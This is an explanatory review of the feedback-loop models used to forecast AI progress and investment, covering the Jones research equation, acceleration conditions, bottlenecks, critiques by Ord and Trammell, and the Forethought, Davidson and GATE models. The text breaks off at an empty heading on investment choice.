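# How feedback-loop models of AI progress and investment are built, calibrated and tested

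## What a feedback-loop model of AI progress contains

A feedback-loop model of AI progress is a set of equations in which the results of AI development become inputs to further development. Researchers build these models to work out whether progress will speed up, stay steady or slow down, and which quantity would have to change to alter the answer. Nearly all contain a research loop, and many add an investment loop.

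In the research loop, better AI systems write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, which speeds up the search for better algorithms, and those algorithms yield better AI systems. In the investment loop, better AI earns revenue or attracts investors, and developers spend the money on chips, which let them train stronger models and run more experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), economists at several universities and at the AI evaluation group METR, note that investors' expectations finance AI laboratories' budgets more than current revenue does, so a model that ties chip purchases to revenue alone leaves out most of the funding.

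The investment loop can describe one company or a whole economy. It is clearly already operating at the company level, where a company's models improve, its income grows and it buys more chips. There is much less evidence that it is operating across the whole economy, since AI's measured contribution to GDP remains small. Some authors also divide the hardware side further. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note, separates AI that designs better chips from AI and robots that build more of them.

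### The parts of a loop

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which it changes. A developer's installed compute is a stock, and the chips it adds each month, minus those it retires, are the flow. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) points out that only flows can change a stock. If investors stopped paying for new chips, the existing chips would keep running, so research would continue at roughly its present scale but stop growing. A modeller who confused the stock with the flow would wrongly predict that research would collapse as soon as the money stopped.

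These models also treat knowledge as a stock, usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which is the inverse of the training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues set that level at the accuracy in predicting text that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, reached in training. The training compute needed to match it fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so *A* rose 700-fold, or about two and a half times a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by *A*, so a developer that doubles its training compute while its algorithms become three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. Multiplying the two assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale of training, but there is some evidence that it helps more at the largest scales.

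Research effort, written *R*, is an index that combines human researchers, AI labour and experiment compute (the compute spent on testing ideas, as opposed to final training runs or serving users). Suppose a laboratory spends half its research budget on people and half on experiment compute. If it adds 2% to its staff and 10% to its compute, *R* grows by about 6%, the average of the two weighted by spending. These weights hold only for small changes around the present mix. A laboratory with ten times the chips but the same few people to think of experiments would gain much less research effort than the weights imply.

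An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one-percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, sets the elasticity of research progress to research compute at one half. Quadrupling the compute then doubles the pace of research. If compute doubles every six months, the pace doubles every twelve months.

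These links form loops. In a reinforcing loop, such as the two above, an increase in a quantity leads to a further increase in it. A balancing loop counteracts the change that started it. The standard example in research is the exhaustion of easy ideas, in which each improvement in algorithms leaves fewer simple improvements to find and so slows the next discovery. To tell the two kinds apart, a modeller marks each link plus if cause and effect move in the same direction and minus if they move in opposite directions, then multiplies the signs around the loop. The exhaustion loop has one minus (more efficiency leaves fewer easy ideas), so the product is negative and the loop is balancing. *A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution* (2025) reports a similar pair in technology development generally, where funding and new users reinforce the spread of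 a technology while long regulatory phases and rework slow it.

Feedback loops also take time. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a gain in AI's research ability feeds back only through a validated successor system, after a delay that covers the whole development process, and the successor realizes only a fraction of the potential gain. If an AI halves the time needed to write training code this month, that gain doesn't help the next round until developers have trained, tested and deployed the model that the code produces.

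A modeller must also draw a boundary between endogenous quantities, which the loop determines, and exogenous ones, which are set outside it, as the number of human researchers is in many models. The boundary affects whether acceleration counts as self-sustaining, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising even though every input from outside the loop stays fixed. For example, AI progress might speed up because investors keep doubling their spending. If investment is exogenous, the acceleration is not self-sustaining, because it would end when the doublings stopped. If investment is modelled as a result of better AI, the same acceleration may count as self-sustaining, so two modellers can agree on the facts and still classify it differently.

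### When a reinforcing loop accelerates

A reinforcing loop does not have to speed up, as Forethought shows with a small numerical example. In it, 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output becomes new input, so input grows by 2 units, or 1%. If 400 units of input later produce 40 units of output, 4 go back in and growth is still 1%, which is a steady exponential rate. If the 400 units instead produce 80, growth rises to 2%, and if 800 units then produce 320, it rises to 4%. If the 400 units produce only 30, growth falls to 0.75%.

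The key parameter is the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles, which many authors call *r*. Growth accelerates if *r* is above one and slows if it is below one. For AI software, the corresponding quantity is the return to research, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for one sustained doubling of research effort. Forethought offers human population as a historical case of *r* above one. Population took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million at the start of the common era, 140 years to double from its 1760 level, and 40 years to double from its 1960 level. As the population grew, people farmed more land and also thought of better ways to farm.

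This kind of acceleration eventually ends. As a system nears a physical limit, *r* drops below one and the curve bends into an S. In Ford's terms, dominance shifts from a reinforcing loop to a balancing one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish some ideas that people often conflate. AI could match humans at research, at the same cost, without progress accelerating, because returns might diminish too fast or another input, such as experiment compute, might run short. Acceleration might also be temporary. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme mathematical case in which capability goes to infinity in finite time.

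### What a model adds to a trend line

To extend a trend line, a forecaster needs only past values of one quantity and the assumption that whatever drove it will continue. *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2015) distinguishes empirical models, such as regressions, which are built purely from data, from structural models, which contain the system's causal relationships. A structural model, such as a feedback model, may add little while every input keeps growing at its old rate. Economists call a period of constant growth rates a balanced growth path, and along it a feedback model and a trend line can give the same forecast.

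A feedback-loop model and a straight-line extrapolation give different forecasts when conditions change. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives an example. Its capability index starts at 0 with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all of a developer's human coders, and ends at 1 with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. For the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the top of the index as at the bottom, and compute doubles every six months. With these settings, the index reaches its halfway point after about 15 months and covers the second half in about 3. A straight line through the first 15 months would have predicted another 15 months for the second half.

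The same settings can also show what would happen if compute growth slowed, which a trend line can't do because it has no compute variable. If compute stays at its starting level and the share that goes to research is constant, the first half of the index takes about 24 months and the second just under 8. Within this model, a complete stop to compute growth therefore adds about 14 months, but progress still accelerates.

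The figure depends on assumptions, though, including the tenfold speed-up and the elasticity of one half, and nobody has yet seen an AI at the top of that index do research. Larger models quickly need more assumptions. When Cunningham and colleagues add the investment loop to their research loop, they have five more elasticities to estimate, and they found no data on one part of the research loop, the share of research budgets that goes to running AI systems as researchers. If the inputs keep growing as before, a trend line has fewer assumptions that could be wrong. A feedback model is worth building when a forecaster has reason to expect that growth to change, or when AI begins to do work that people used to do.

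### Calibration, verification and validation

*Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) distinguishes three ways that modellers gain confidence in a model: calibration, verification and validation, the last two of which are synonyms in ordinary English. Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters so that its output agrees better with a data set, for example by trying different returns to research until the computed path of algorithmic efficiency follows the historical one. Verification means showing that the computer program correctly carries out the equations. It should catch a coding error that makes compute double every six weeks when the equations have it doubling every six months. Validation means showing that the model is accurate enough for its intended use.

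Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A perfectly coded model can rest on a false picture of research. Good calibration shows only that a model can match the data used to tune it, which is not hard with enough adjustable parameters. Good predictions do not establish that the mechanism is right either, because, as Rykiel warns, a model's output can agree with observation even when the causes inside it differ from those in the real system. This warning is especially relevant to AI because research effort, compute and capability have all risen together for years, so different causal explanations could reproduce the same curves.

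Validation needs a stated purpose. Sargent argues that modellers should set the required accuracy before building a model, or very early on, and should judge its validity separately for each question it is meant to answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, recommends reading the results of *GATE* (2025), its model of AI automation and the economy, as a qualitative description of key dynamics, and advises against treating them as precise predictions. Quoting a growth rate from *GATE* as a forecast for a particular year goes against this advice.

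A validation also holds only for the conditions under which it was done, and Rykiel says the modeller must validate again when the context changes. This is a problem for feedback models of AI, because their data come mostly from years in which humans did the research, while the questions people most want answered concern years in which AI does it. Sargent considers the ability to collect data on the system the most important factor in validation, and there is hardly any to collect for that later period.

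Writers use these words differently, so it helps to check what each one means by them. Rykiel notes that one well-known ecologist used "verification" for what Rykiel calls calibration, and a claim to have "validated" a model of AI progress may mean only that its curve passes near the old data points.

### Where the models come from

The idea of the research loop is older than any attempt to measure it. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually dated 1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The argument establishes a reinforcing loop but not that *r* exceeds one, since each design might be harder to improve than the last.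 Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later recast Good's idea as a problem about the growth rate of reinvested intelligence, which is closer to something one could estimate.

General methods for modelling feedback loops developed separately. In the 1950s General Electric could not explain why its appliance plants worked three or four shifts in some years and laid off half their staff a few years later. Forrester, an engineer at MIT, recalls in *The beginning of system dynamics* that he simulated the company's hiring and inventory rules week by week with a pencil and a notebook page. Employment could swing even when incoming orders stayed constant, so the company's own rules were enough to cause the swings. He developed this work into system dynamics, the field that supplied the terms "stocks" and "flows", and in 1971 he applied it to the whole planet in *World Dynamics*.

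The equations also draw on the theory of economic growth. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), the economist Charles Jones treated new ideas as the product of researchers and the existing stock of ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues begin their account of AI from his model. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) restates the theory's best-known result, that population growth ultimately drives long-run growth, whereas saving and the intensity of research mainly determine levels. If ideas keep getting harder to find, the number of researchers must keep growing to maintain the pace. AI undermines this conclusion because, once data centres can supply researchers, the size of the research force depends on compute and algorithms, which the loop itself produces.

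Economists took up this possibility in 2017, when Philippe Aghion and colleagues derived conditions under which automation by AI could make growth accelerate. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model centred on compute, and GATE followed in 2025. In 2026, Davidson and three co-authors published a general theory of growth with several linked loops, and Cunningham and colleagues build on that theory. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites Jones's paper and half a dozen works by Davidson, which fairly reflects where these models come from.

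Most current models of AI progress come from growth economics, and few come from system dynamics. The economists have borrowed the practice of drawing stocks and flows separately, but they mainly study long-run growth rates and the conditions under which these rise. They pay less attention than Forrester would have to delays and to the swings a system can generate on its own. But *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* builds the delay into the research loop, and *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* finds swings inside a growth model. In that model, a large stock of knowledge can make new ideas so hard to produce that innovation drops sharply. The stock then shrinks, and ideas become easier to find again.

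## Writing the research loop as equations

### The Jones equation

To turn the research loop into equations, a modeller needs a rule for how fast a given amount of research effort improves algorithms. Most take it from Charles Jones's 1995 growth model. With *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *R* for research effort, the rule is

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

where dA/dt is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency rises. Many versions put a constant in front of the right-hand side, which only sets the units.

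The exponent λ is the elasticity of that speed to research effort. It is usually below one because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, an effect economists call stepping on toes. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort makes progress about 52% faster. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, R^λ / A^β. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 29% for the same research effort.

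With *R* fixed, growth slows but never stops whenever β is positive. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If β is 0.5, that is 1.41 times as long, and *A* eventually grows roughly with the square of time instead of exponentially. If research effort grows at a constant rate, *A* eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, where λ/β is the return to research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this relation to the whole economy, with research effort growing at 4% a year and productivity at 1.25%, which implies a return of about 0.3.

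### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that compute is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*. (This assumes that an algorithm which halves the compute needed to train a model is worth as much as one that halves the compute needed to run it.) Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

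dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of A^(λ−β). The growth rate now rises with *A* if λ is larger than β, that is, if λ/β exceeds one. Ideas still get harder to find, but the supply of researchers grows fast enough to make up for it.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the next two take about 0.93 and 0.87 years. The times for infinitely many doublings add up to a finite total of 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 years, at which point *A* goes to infinity. If β is 0.75 instead, each doubling takes 2^0.15, or about 1.11, times as long as the last, so *A* keeps growing but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

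The two cases are hard to tell apart until much of the forecast period has passed. Three doublings take 2.8 years in the accelerating case and 3.3 years in the slowing one, a gap that noisy data could easily hide. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about 7.5 years in the accelerating case and nearly 17 in the slowing one.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) derives the same threshold and notes that holding compute fixed makes the model conservative in one respect, since compute will probably keep growing. Modellers rarely take the infinity literally. They expect the equation to stop describing reality some time before the date of divergence, and hope that it holds for a useful period until then.

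### Adding capability

Algorithmic efficiency contributes to research by making the models that do the research more capable. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add capability, *C*, as a separate variable that depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. They hold training compute fixed at first.

A rise in *A* now affects the speed of progress in two ways. There is a direct effect, because the remaining ideas are harder to find, and its elasticity is the 1 − β of the Jones equation. There is also an effect that runs through capability. If a 1% rise in *A* raises *C* by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in *C* makes algorithms improve 0.8% faster, the rise in *A* makes them improve 0.4% faster by this route. The two elasticities multiply because they lie along the same loop, while the results for separate loops add up. Progress accelerates if

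(1 − β) + (elasticity of progress to *C*) × (elasticity of *C* to *A*) > 1

The threshold is one because the growth rate is dA/dt divided by *A*. When *A* rises by 1%, dA/dt has to rise by more than 1% for the growth rate to go up. With β = 0.5, the numbers above give 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so growth slows. If better capability made algorithms improve 1.2% faster instead of 0.8%, the sum would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

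To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues assume that all research inputs combine into the single index *R*. The condition then becomes that the product of three factors exceeds one: the return to research, the elasticity of research effort to capability, and the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. If both elasticities equal one, the condition reduces to λ/β > 1. This form lets researchers use separate data for each factor, but it requires the difficulty of finding new ideas to affect every kind of research input in the same way.

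Splitting capability in two shows that algorithms could accelerate while other abilities improve little. Suppose AI gets steadily better at tuning training code, where results can be tested quickly, but gains less and less at work for which training data are scarce. Only the first ability feeds back into research, so only it appears in the condition for algorithms to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for broad capabilities to accelerate too adds a term for how the elasticity of broad capability to *A* changes as *A* rises. If that elasticity falls quickly enough, broad capabilities do not accelerate even though algorithms do.

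### Bottlenecks

Research effort combines several inputs, and the formula for combining them can decide whether the loop accelerates. The simplest common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function, R = L^α · E^(1−α), where *L* is the labour of human and AI researchers and *E* is experiment compute. The main alternative is the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

R = [a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

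Here *a* is a weight and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. The table shows what happens when a laboratory adds labour but no compute, with both inputs starting at 1 and weighted equally.

| Labour | Research effort, Cobb-Douglas | Research effort, CES with σ = 0.5 |
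|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 2.00 |

Under Cobb-Douglas, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, whereas under CES with σ = 0.5, adding labour alone can at most double research effort. For a 10% increase in labour, though, the two functions agree to within a fraction of a percent. Data from laboratories whose mix of people and chips has changed only moderately are therefore of little use for predicting the case that matters, in which automation multiplies labour by hundreds. Attempts to estimate σ have so far been inconclusive.

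Even under the generous Cobb-Douglas assumption, acceleration is harder to achieve when compute is fixed, because it requires λα/β > 1. With α = 0.5, the earlier example of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 no longer accelerates, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The calculation that reached infinity in 15 years left out experiments. If σ is below one and experiment compute stays fixed, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, so *R* is nearly constant and any positive β slows growth.

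The ceiling of 2 in the table arises for the same reason as the limit in Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a faster processor makes half of a program's work instantaneous, the program runs at most twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar case in AI training, where two necessary processes use compute and AI can improve only one of them. If each process initially uses half the compute, making the improvable one ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, and no further improvement to it can raise overall efficiency more than twofold. The loop may accelerate for a while and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. A spurt may also end because a component is near its own limit. For example, low-level chip code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can improve only by a factor of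 two.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to putting all researchers on one scale, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many complementary tasks, only some of which AI can do. Even unlimited AI labour can then raise research output only to the output of the human researchers alone divided by (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ)), where *s* is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, automating half the tasks allows at most about six times the original output, and automating 90% allows about 370 times. If σ were zero, the limits would be 2 and 10 times, as in Amdahl's law.

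This model produces an explosion only if the cost of running AI on tasks it can already do and the share of tasks that only humans can do both fall fast enough. Cheaper AI labour helps little while human-only tasks slow the research, and automating more tasks without adding AI labour leaves less of it for each task. But an explosion remains possible even if some tasks always need a person. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. However, Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments could still stop an explosion that the model allows.

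### What the equation assumes about time

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Ord argues that the Jones equation makes it too easy for *A* to reach infinity in finite time. In models where dA/dt is *A* raised to a constant power, *A* always reaches infinity at a finite date if its growth rate rises with *A*. More generally, if dA/dt is some function f(A), the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the current value of *A* to infinity. For f(A) = A · log A, this integral is infinite, so *A* grows extremely fast and its growth rate keeps rising, but it stays finite at every date.

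Ord thinks this formula could be right if each AI researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from each other. But even a small amount of duplicated work would make it wrong. This objection would be minor on its own, but it is only part of the critique.

The more serious problem is that a differential equation lets every gain feed back immediately, without the delay of a development cycle. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If it can never fall below a month, a year contains at most twelve trips, and twelve finite gains cannot add up to infinity. A singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Then even modest gains per trip are enough, provided *A* has no upper bound.

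In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. This requires the time to design and make a new chip to fall towards zero. Ord considers that very unlikely, since a new method of pretraining takes months and a new kind of chip lithography can take decades. He expects the time between generations to fall to some minimum. Speed would then grow exponentially, at a faster rate than before, until it flattened near a ceiling.

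This is a strong argument against a literal singularity, which few modellers expected, but a much weaker reason to expect manageable progress. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the curve kept its present shape, each year would still bring a decade's worth of advances.

The critique matters more in practice for measurement. Whether *A* diverges depends on f(A) at all higher values of *A*, so an elasticity above one over the observed range cannot prove that an explosion is under way, and a value below one cannot rule it out. Ord still counts such measurements as limited evidence, and recommends also tracking how the elasticity changes and how far generation times can fall. Cunningham and colleagues accept part of this, since they allow that their own condition may hold now and fail later.

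Whether capability is growing faster than exponentially can also depend on the units used to measure it. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating, but exponentially in their odds of winning, because Elo is a logarithm of playing strength. The choice of units usually doesn't affect whether capability diverges, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

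### Research that cannot run in parallel

The Jones equation also makes the convenient assumption that λ stays the same however large *R* becomes. If doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 52% today, doubling it will do the same when there are a billion of them. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in the Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. For example, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to find the improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

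AI research has similar limits. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any of them. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Trammell therefore adds a variable for parallelization technology, the tools for dividing and coordinating research, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Effective research effort equals whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the technology for using them together.

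If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual condition on λ/β still applies. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still occurs, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. So an explosion on fixed inputs still requires a λ/β of at least one, but a value above one no longer guarantees it.

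The constraint may be looser for AI than for people. Copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately, so switching from human to AI researchers might greatly increase, once, how many can work together. AI researchers might also get smarter, and the constraint on numbers doesn't limit progress that comes from each researcher having better ideas. But copies of one model tend to share its biases, which makes a large team less useful than its size suggests.

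Nobody yet knows where the limit lies. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed period. In historical data, the inefficiency of working in parallel is mixed with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and fixing the period separates the two.

### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

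*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* keeps the delay in the loop and borrows an idea from epidemiology. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other, whether the disease takes days or years to pass on. The paper's recursive reproduction number plays the same role for gains in AI capability. It is

χ · a / h

where *a* is the proportional increase in research productivity from a small gain in capability, χ is the fraction of that increase which survives testing, training and deployment, and *h* is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above one, a small gain leads to a larger gain in the next round of development. Below one, its effects die out.

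If AI does all the research, nothing gets lost on the way and capability means the logarithm of *A*, then *a* equals λ and *h* equals β, so the reproduction number is λ/β, as in the earlier conditions. The general pace of research does not appear in the new form. A laboratory that triples its staff and its chips may progress much faster, but in the basic model it speeds up both the feedback and the exhaustion of ideas, so the ratio stays the same. Progress can therefore be very fast without being self-amplifying, and self-amplifying progress can look ordinary because the amplification is slow just above the threshold. This means a steep benchmark curve can't show which regime AI is in.

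The delay limits how quickly amplification can become visible. However much research effort a laboratory adds, a small gain cannot grow faster than the logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the delay. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the effect of an improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double. Cutting the delay to one month reduces this minimum to about four months. This is a milder version of Ord's point about generation time, and probably a more useful one, because it concerns finite, measurable speeds.

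Speed and feedback are harder to separate outside the basic model. If AI produces candidate improvements faster than people can check them, a smaller fraction gets through and χ falls. Self-amplification can also stop on its own, because *h* rises as a research approach nears its limits, and resume when a new approach allows further improvement.

When laboratories learn from each other, each can be below the threshold while the group is above it. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and gains at each feed into the other with a strength of 0.4. The combined reproduction number is 1.1. A modeller who measured only the effects within each laboratory would wrongly conclude that gains were dying out.

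### A simulation of the software loop

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts numbers into these equations to simulate a software intelligence explosion, an acceleration that comes from better software alone, with compute fixed. The simulation begins when AI takes over all AI research, which Forethought defines as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving 900 times the cognitive labour. It uses the Jones equation with a Cobb-Douglas mix of labour and experiment compute, and a limit on how good software can get.

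The program simulates one doubling of software at a time. After each doubling, it multiplies the doubling time by 2^(β−λα), which shortens the doubling time if *r* (here λα/β) is above one. It then lowers *r* by a fixed step, chosen so that *r* reaches zero at the limit. Forethought runs the program many times with values drawn from the following ranges.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
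| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λα, the gain from adding parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than 900 because experiments and duplicated work limit it. With λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while having them think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Faster thinking helps more because it doesn't add duplicated work. Together, the two changes make progress 15 times as fast. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI will already have found some of the easy improvements.

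In 57% of the runs, software alone delivers at least three years' worth of recent AI progress within one year, and in 18% it delivers at least ten. Within four months, the figures are 41% and 12%. Because Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, three years' worth means six years of software progress at the recent pace. Forethought concludes that progress could easily be more than three times as fast for a year, and possibly more than ten times, but not thirty times without a major change in how AI works. It also says it puts little faith in the specific numbers.

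At the median values, most of the speed in such a run comes from the eightfold jump at the beginning. The feedback adds comparatively little, because each early doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and *r* falls below one after a sixth of the distance to the limit. This makes the result less sensitive to whether *r* is just above or below one, and more sensitive to the initial speed-up, for which much of the evidence is researchers' guesses about AI systems they had never used.

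It also depends heavily on the Cobb-Douglas function. With the CES function from the earlier table, 900 times the labour would not quite double research effort, and the loop could raise it hardly any further. Forethought identifies its choice of Cobb-Douglas as an important assumption.

Ord's point about generation time also applies here. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling take about 11 days. If developers need three months to train each new model, each model would have to contain about eight doublings' worth of improvements, found without help from the models in between. Some improvements, such as better tools around an existing model, need no retraining. For the others, Forethought ran a variant in which part of the software progress goes into making training runs shorter. In that variant, it was still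 probable that one year would bring three years of progress, and still unlikely that it would bring ten.

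## Adding investment and compute to the loop

The equations so far have mostly held compute fixed, to test whether better software alone could sustain acceleration. But compute is growing very fast. Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate that the total number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. To make a model produce that growth itself, a modeller needs a rule for how much people will spend on compute. The main models treat the engineering similarly but use very different spending rules, and much of the forecast depends on the rule.

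### Following the money

A more capable model earns its developer more revenue or, across the economy, raises total output. Somebody then decides how much of this income and of investors' money to spend on chips and data centres, which add to the effective compute for training the next model.

The elasticities along a loop multiply, so one low elasticity weakens the whole loop. Suppose 10% more capability raises revenue by 5%, chip purchases grow in proportion to revenue, and 10% more compute raises capability by 4%. A 10% gain in capability then leads to a further gain of only 2% after one trip round the loop. By itself, the investment loop would produce smaller gains each time round, though it could still strengthen the research loop.

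Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had combined capital spending of $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to figures that the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter results and Tom's Hardware reported in 2026. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, and leave out spending by every other buyer of AI chips.

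Developers' revenue is smaller and less certain. OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's annualized revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. The Business Times reported over $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion in late September. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July. These figures are unaudited, and they scale up a recent period to a full year, so a fast-growing company will have earned less over the previous twelve months. Even at face value, the two developers' combined revenue is roughly $105 billion to $135 billion a year, a fraction of what the four large companies plan to spend.

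### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model closes the feedback loop by using a rule of thumb for spending. Davidson assumes that AI trained with more effective compute can do a larger share of the tasks that people do. He asks how long it would take to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them.

Two parameters set the distance to an AI that can do everything. The first is the effective compute needed to train it. Epoch AI's GATE paper gives Davidson's median estimate as 10^36 FLOP (floating point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). That is about 20 billion times the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra, which the paper treats as the largest training run at the start of 2025. The second parameter is the "FLOP gap", the ratio between this requirement and the compute at which AI begins to have a large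 economic effect. If the gap is a factor of 10,000, effective compute crosses it in four years when growing tenfold a year and in two years when growing a hundredfold.

The growth rate changes during the crossing because AI that can do some tasks takes over part of the work in software research, chip design and the rest of the economy. Hardware research has a strong effect in this model. Davidson estimated from data on graphics chips between 2006 and 2022 that each doubling of hardware research effort yields about 5.2 doublings of computing power per dollar.

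The shares of world output that go to chips and to research grow at rates the user chooses. They grow faster once AI is useful enough to "wake up" investors, and they stop growing at a chosen maximum. This makes it easy to match recent spending, but the wake-up is the only way AI's usefulness affects investors' decisions. If each dollar of compute became twice as profitable after the wake-up, they would still devote the same share of output to it.

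### GATE's three modules

GATE, Epoch AI's model from 2025, replaces the rule of thumb with a calculation of how much would be worth spending. Its first module converts spending on chips, hardware research and software research into effective compute. Both kinds of research follow the Jones equation, with an added factor that slows progress as it approaches the technical limits. Halfway to the limit on a logarithmic scale, this factor halves the rate of progress. A better algorithm immediately gets more out of every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only as people buy new chips. About 30% of the chip stock wears out each year.

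The second module ranks all tasks from easiest to hardest and turns effective compute into automation. Between Davidson's two thresholds, every tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional share of tasks, so a FLOP gap of 10,000 means four equal steps. Using more compute to run a model can substitute for some training. At the default setting, running a model with 100 times the compute has the same effect as a tenfold larger training run, up to a limit.

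The same module calculates the number of "digital workers" by dividing the compute available for a task by the compute needed to produce one worker's output. By default, the hardest task requires 10^24 FLOP a year per worker, a billion times more than the easiest. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so one digital worker on the hardest task would need about thirty of these chips.

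In the third module, human and digital workers combine with ordinary capital to produce the world's output. The tasks are complements, so the ones only humans can do limit total output. Under the default parameters and with capital fixed, an unlimited number of digital workers on half of all tasks could raise output to at most twice its original level if the displaced humans stopped working, or about 3.1 times if they all moved to the remaining tasks. With 90% of tasks automated, the limits are 10 times and about 45 times. GATE assumes by default that people move freely, which is the more favourable assumption for growth.

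### Choosing investment, and paying for speed

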